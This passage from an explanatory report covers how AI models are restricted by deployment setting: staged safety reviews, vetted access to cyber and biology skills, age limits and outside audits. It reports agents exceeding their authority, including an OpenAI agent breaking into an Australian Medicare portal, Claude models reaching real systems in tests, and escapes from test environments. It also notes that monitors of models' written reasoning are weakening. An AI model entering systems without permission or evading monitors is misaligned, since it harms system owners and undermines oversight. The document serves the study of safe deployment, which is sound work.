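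| Somebody withholds or alters incident records | Suspend every setting where people may be present | Complete records, and an independent check of the evidence behind each approval |

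## Restricting AI models that have no body

A language model can cause harm without a body, for example by giving a child harmful advice, copying private files or sending money to the wrong account. Its developer, like the developer of version 8, therefore has to decide where each version may run and on what conditions. Most of the limits concern access, because a model in one country can change a computer in another within seconds.

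### What a setting is for a model

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent, a model that can operate software, to book and change appointments. The agent's version includes the model's weights, its written instructions, the tools it can use and the filters that block some requests. If the clinic removes a filter or lets the agent edit medical records, it creates a new version, even though the weights are the same.

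Developers and their customers use models in roughly five settings:

| Setting | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Whom a mistake could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated research | Researchers | Test copies of systems | Nobody outside the laboratory, if the isolation works |
| Staff use | The developer's employees | The internet, internal messages and source code | The company, its customers and anyone with a system online |
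| Vetted outside users | Approved specialists | Skills that the developer withholds from others | Victims of a user who deceived the developer or lost a password |
| General public | Anyone who signs up | Whatever the product offers | Users, including children and people who are ill |
| Live accounts or infrastructure | Whoever connects the agent | Email, payments, records or machines | Anyone who relies on those systems |

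The last row overlaps with the others because an employee and a member of the public can both connect an agent to a live account. The written description of the setting should therefore cover who uses the model separately from what the model can change.

Human presence meant who might be standing near the warehouse robot, but for a model it means whom the output can affect and whether a person checks an action before it takes effect. The person at risk is often not the user. For example, a receptionist gives the clinic's agent its instructions, but a patient misses treatment if the agent cancels the wrong appointment.

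When a person must check every action, the checks soon become a formality. If the clinic's agent proposes 400 changes a day and the receptionist spends five seconds on each, the checks take 33 minutes. If 1% of the changes are wrong and the receptionist catches three-quarters of those, one bad change still gets through each day. The clinic would do better to let the agent make easily reversed changes without approval, such as moving a routine check-up by an hour, and have a person spend a full minute on each proposal to cancel an operation.

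### OpenAI's review between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how the protections change between stages.

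| Stage | Main protections | Evidence before entry |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of the isolation, repeated while research continues |
| Staff use | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Outside release | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse | More safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

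Moving an AI model from research to staff use is like removing the fence around a robot. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Employees use the model with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a major change in risk.

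Moving a model out of isolation also requires different evidence. A month without trouble in isolation could mean that the model behaves well or only that the barriers held, and those barriers will not be there in the next stage. One of OpenAI's tests replays records of its employees' coding work to measure how a new model tends to behave. This resembles shadow running and, like it, probably tests single decisions better than long sequences.

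OpenAI monitors all activity by its most capable models when staff use them. It also generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to run a tool called Auto-Review, which refers potentially dangerous actions back to the user so that they can concentrate on a few decisions. But if the tool fails to recognise a dangerous action, a person might not look at it until afterwards.

Far fewer people use a model while it is limited to staff than after release, but staff use can still be more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use inside the company. In mid-July, Anthropic's most capable model was available only to its own staff. An agent inside an AI company may be able to change the code or the monitors that later models depend on, which a customer's agent normally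 cannot do. Deliberate misuse, however, is a bigger worry after public release. A developer should therefore not assume that a model approved for the public is safe for staff to use with wider permissions.

OpenAI's reviews sometimes delay a release. The company held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors found that a research model had gained limited internet access. Pausing all of them was sensible because the same gap could have affected the other models.

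In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. As at Waymo, the company that reviews the release also gains from approving it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. It could therefore relax those practices without breaking the law.

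### Restricted access to cyber and biological skills

A robot's payload limit applies to everyone who operates it, but a developer can give some users access to more of an AI model's abilities than others. This is useful in cybersecurity, where repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* ties such restrictions to two levels of capability. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, so the restrictions apply inside the laboratory as well as to outside use.

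OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model to receive the company's Critical rating for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. By mid-November, OpenAI had also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes. The thresholds may change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

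OpenAI offers stronger capabilities through two programmes restricted to users who have passed a check, 日本時事新聞 reports. Daybreak is for people who defend computer systems, and Rosalind, a life sciences model, is for researchers. For everyone else, filters are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Vetting reduces misuse but cannot eliminate it. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people apply, one in 1,000 intends harm, and the check rejects 95% of those people and 10% of honest applicants. Five people who intend harm would still be approved, and 9,990 honest applicants would be rejected.

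| | Applicants | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend harm | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 9,990 | 89,910 |

The share of users who intend harm falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 18,000, but almost 10,000 honest people lose access. Whether the five remaining dangerous users are too many depends on what one of them could do. The result might be acceptable if the model helps with routine security testing, but it would not be if the model could help with a biological weapon. In that case, the developer would have to keep the most dangerous skills from approved users too.

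The developer still has to watch what approved users do. After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across several accounts, since a request that seems harmless alone may look suspicious alongside others. An approval should also name the person, the purpose and the version. A biologist approved to design enzymes with one version should not automatically get the next one, which may be able to do much more.

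### Limits for under-18s

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, has used one of the strictest age limits. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would cap their chats at two hours a day and gradually lower the cap. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

The 2025 limit barred minors from open-ended chat but not from the whole service. Open-ended chat is a reasonable function to remove first because it is hard to test. A tester can check every scene of a fixed story, but a conversation that lasts for months can reach subjects that nobody tested. A time limit alone does not rule out the worst conversations, just as capping a robot's hours does not make any one hour safer.

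An age limit also depends on identifying children. If 100,000 of a service's million users are under 18 and its age check identifies 90% of those minors, 10,000 remain in the adult version. As in a warehouse aisle, the least prepared person who can get in determines the human-presence class, so a chatbot that asks only for a date of birth counts as open to the public, including children, whatever its terms of use require. Its developer should test what happens when a child uses the adult version.

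### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent left its intended setting after the company's researchers asked it to study public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

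The portal holds non-sensitive information about health care. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that by late September investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. The agent still caused harm, because it entered a government system without permission, and public servants had to find out what it had done and secure the portal.

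OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the event happened "during internal training and evaluation". Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. The version was therefore meant for research, but it could reach live systems that belonged to someone else. A developer can justify leaving out a safeguard in a sealed test, much as an engineer may run a robot arm at full speed in an empty cell, but not once the agent can reach the public internet.

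The task was harmless, so a reviewer who read only the instruction would probably have approved it. The missing limit was on the agent's authority. Permission to research a subject does not include permission to enter private systems, so a written setting for a research agent should specify which outside systems it may use and what it should do when denied access. In most cases, it should report that the data is unavailable.

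It took a long time for the people responsible to learn of the breach:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff there find the email | 84 |
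| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the choice of address.

A worker usually notices at once when a robot hits them, but an organisation may not notice an intrusion for months. This delay weakens the evidence from failure-free trials, which counts only if somebody detects every failure. A count of the agent's clean runs made in July would have included this one. The developer should therefore wait for a thorough search of the logs before counting a period as failure-free, and should have a working emergency contact for every outside system an agent may use.

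Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Because describing a setting to a model does not confine it to that setting, the people running such a test should check the actual connection before every run, as a technician checks that the gate of a robot cell is closed.

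All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one shared fault than to four unrelated ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases, but missed a group of records that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found the same four cases and no others as serious. The wider search is better evidence that such cases were rare, but it could still have missed a kind of incident that its designers did not expect.

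Governments have started to respond. In Australia, Albanese ordered an urgent review, and the country plans AI safety legislation for 2027. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, according to the state's attorney general. EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court to order safeguards.

### Whether good behaviour carries over to a new setting

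A developer that moves a model from research to staff use relies partly on tests done in other settings. Whether those results still apply depends on how well the model generalises to situations unlike those in its training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. They then tested the models as agents that used software tools and faced fictional dilemmas of their own. The rate of misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though the training contained only chat. Training on fictional stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. These improvements lasted through later training.

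A model trained directly on situations like the test did better on the test but not on separate audits. A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere when its training closely resembled the test. Testers need dilemmas that the training team has never seen, in the setting where the model will work.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, were more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiment still shows that some kinds of training can carry over to a very different test, but given this assessment, a developer cannot count on it. Approval for chat should not extend to an agent with live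 accounts until testers have tried the model with the agent's tools and permissions.

A monitor that works well on one version may not work as well on the next either. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a developer approved staff use partly because a monitor caught most problems in the old version, it has to test the monitor again on the new version.

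Even within one setting, a high success rate on single tries can be misleading. Suppose the clinic's agent has a 97% chance of handling each request correctly, and its errors are independent. It would then get five requests in a row right only about 86% of the time, since

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

In practice, a model's errors are rarely independent, because it may fail every time on one wording and never on another. If the clinic's agent misreads one common form of referral letter, it will keep failing patients whose doctors use that form, even if its average accuracy is high. The clinic should test the agent several times on several versions of each request before letting it change appointments unchecked.

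### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside assessors can judge whether a company's tests support its conclusions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for part of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026.

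The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

How long an approval can last depends on why the risk is low. If a robot is safe because its arm is too weak to hurt anyone, the evidence no longer holds once somebody fits a stronger motor. Similarly, an argument based on a model's limited abilities no longer holds for the next, more capable version. A developer that wants to reuse its safety case needs evidence about the safeguards or the model's behaviour, and METR found this evidence weaker.

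METR's October review also shows why an assessor needs private material. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, the reviewers believed the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a company with that power could suppress a less favorable review.

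METR had much more access for its second review, published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a company that is slow to recognise that it has crossed such a threshold may also be slow to apply the stricter conditions that should follow.

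OpenAI has also begun to let assessors in. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first four groups. They will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include a secure workplace at the company, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors should therefore state in their reports which models, settings and records they could examine, so that nobody mistakes a review of one setting for approval of the rest.
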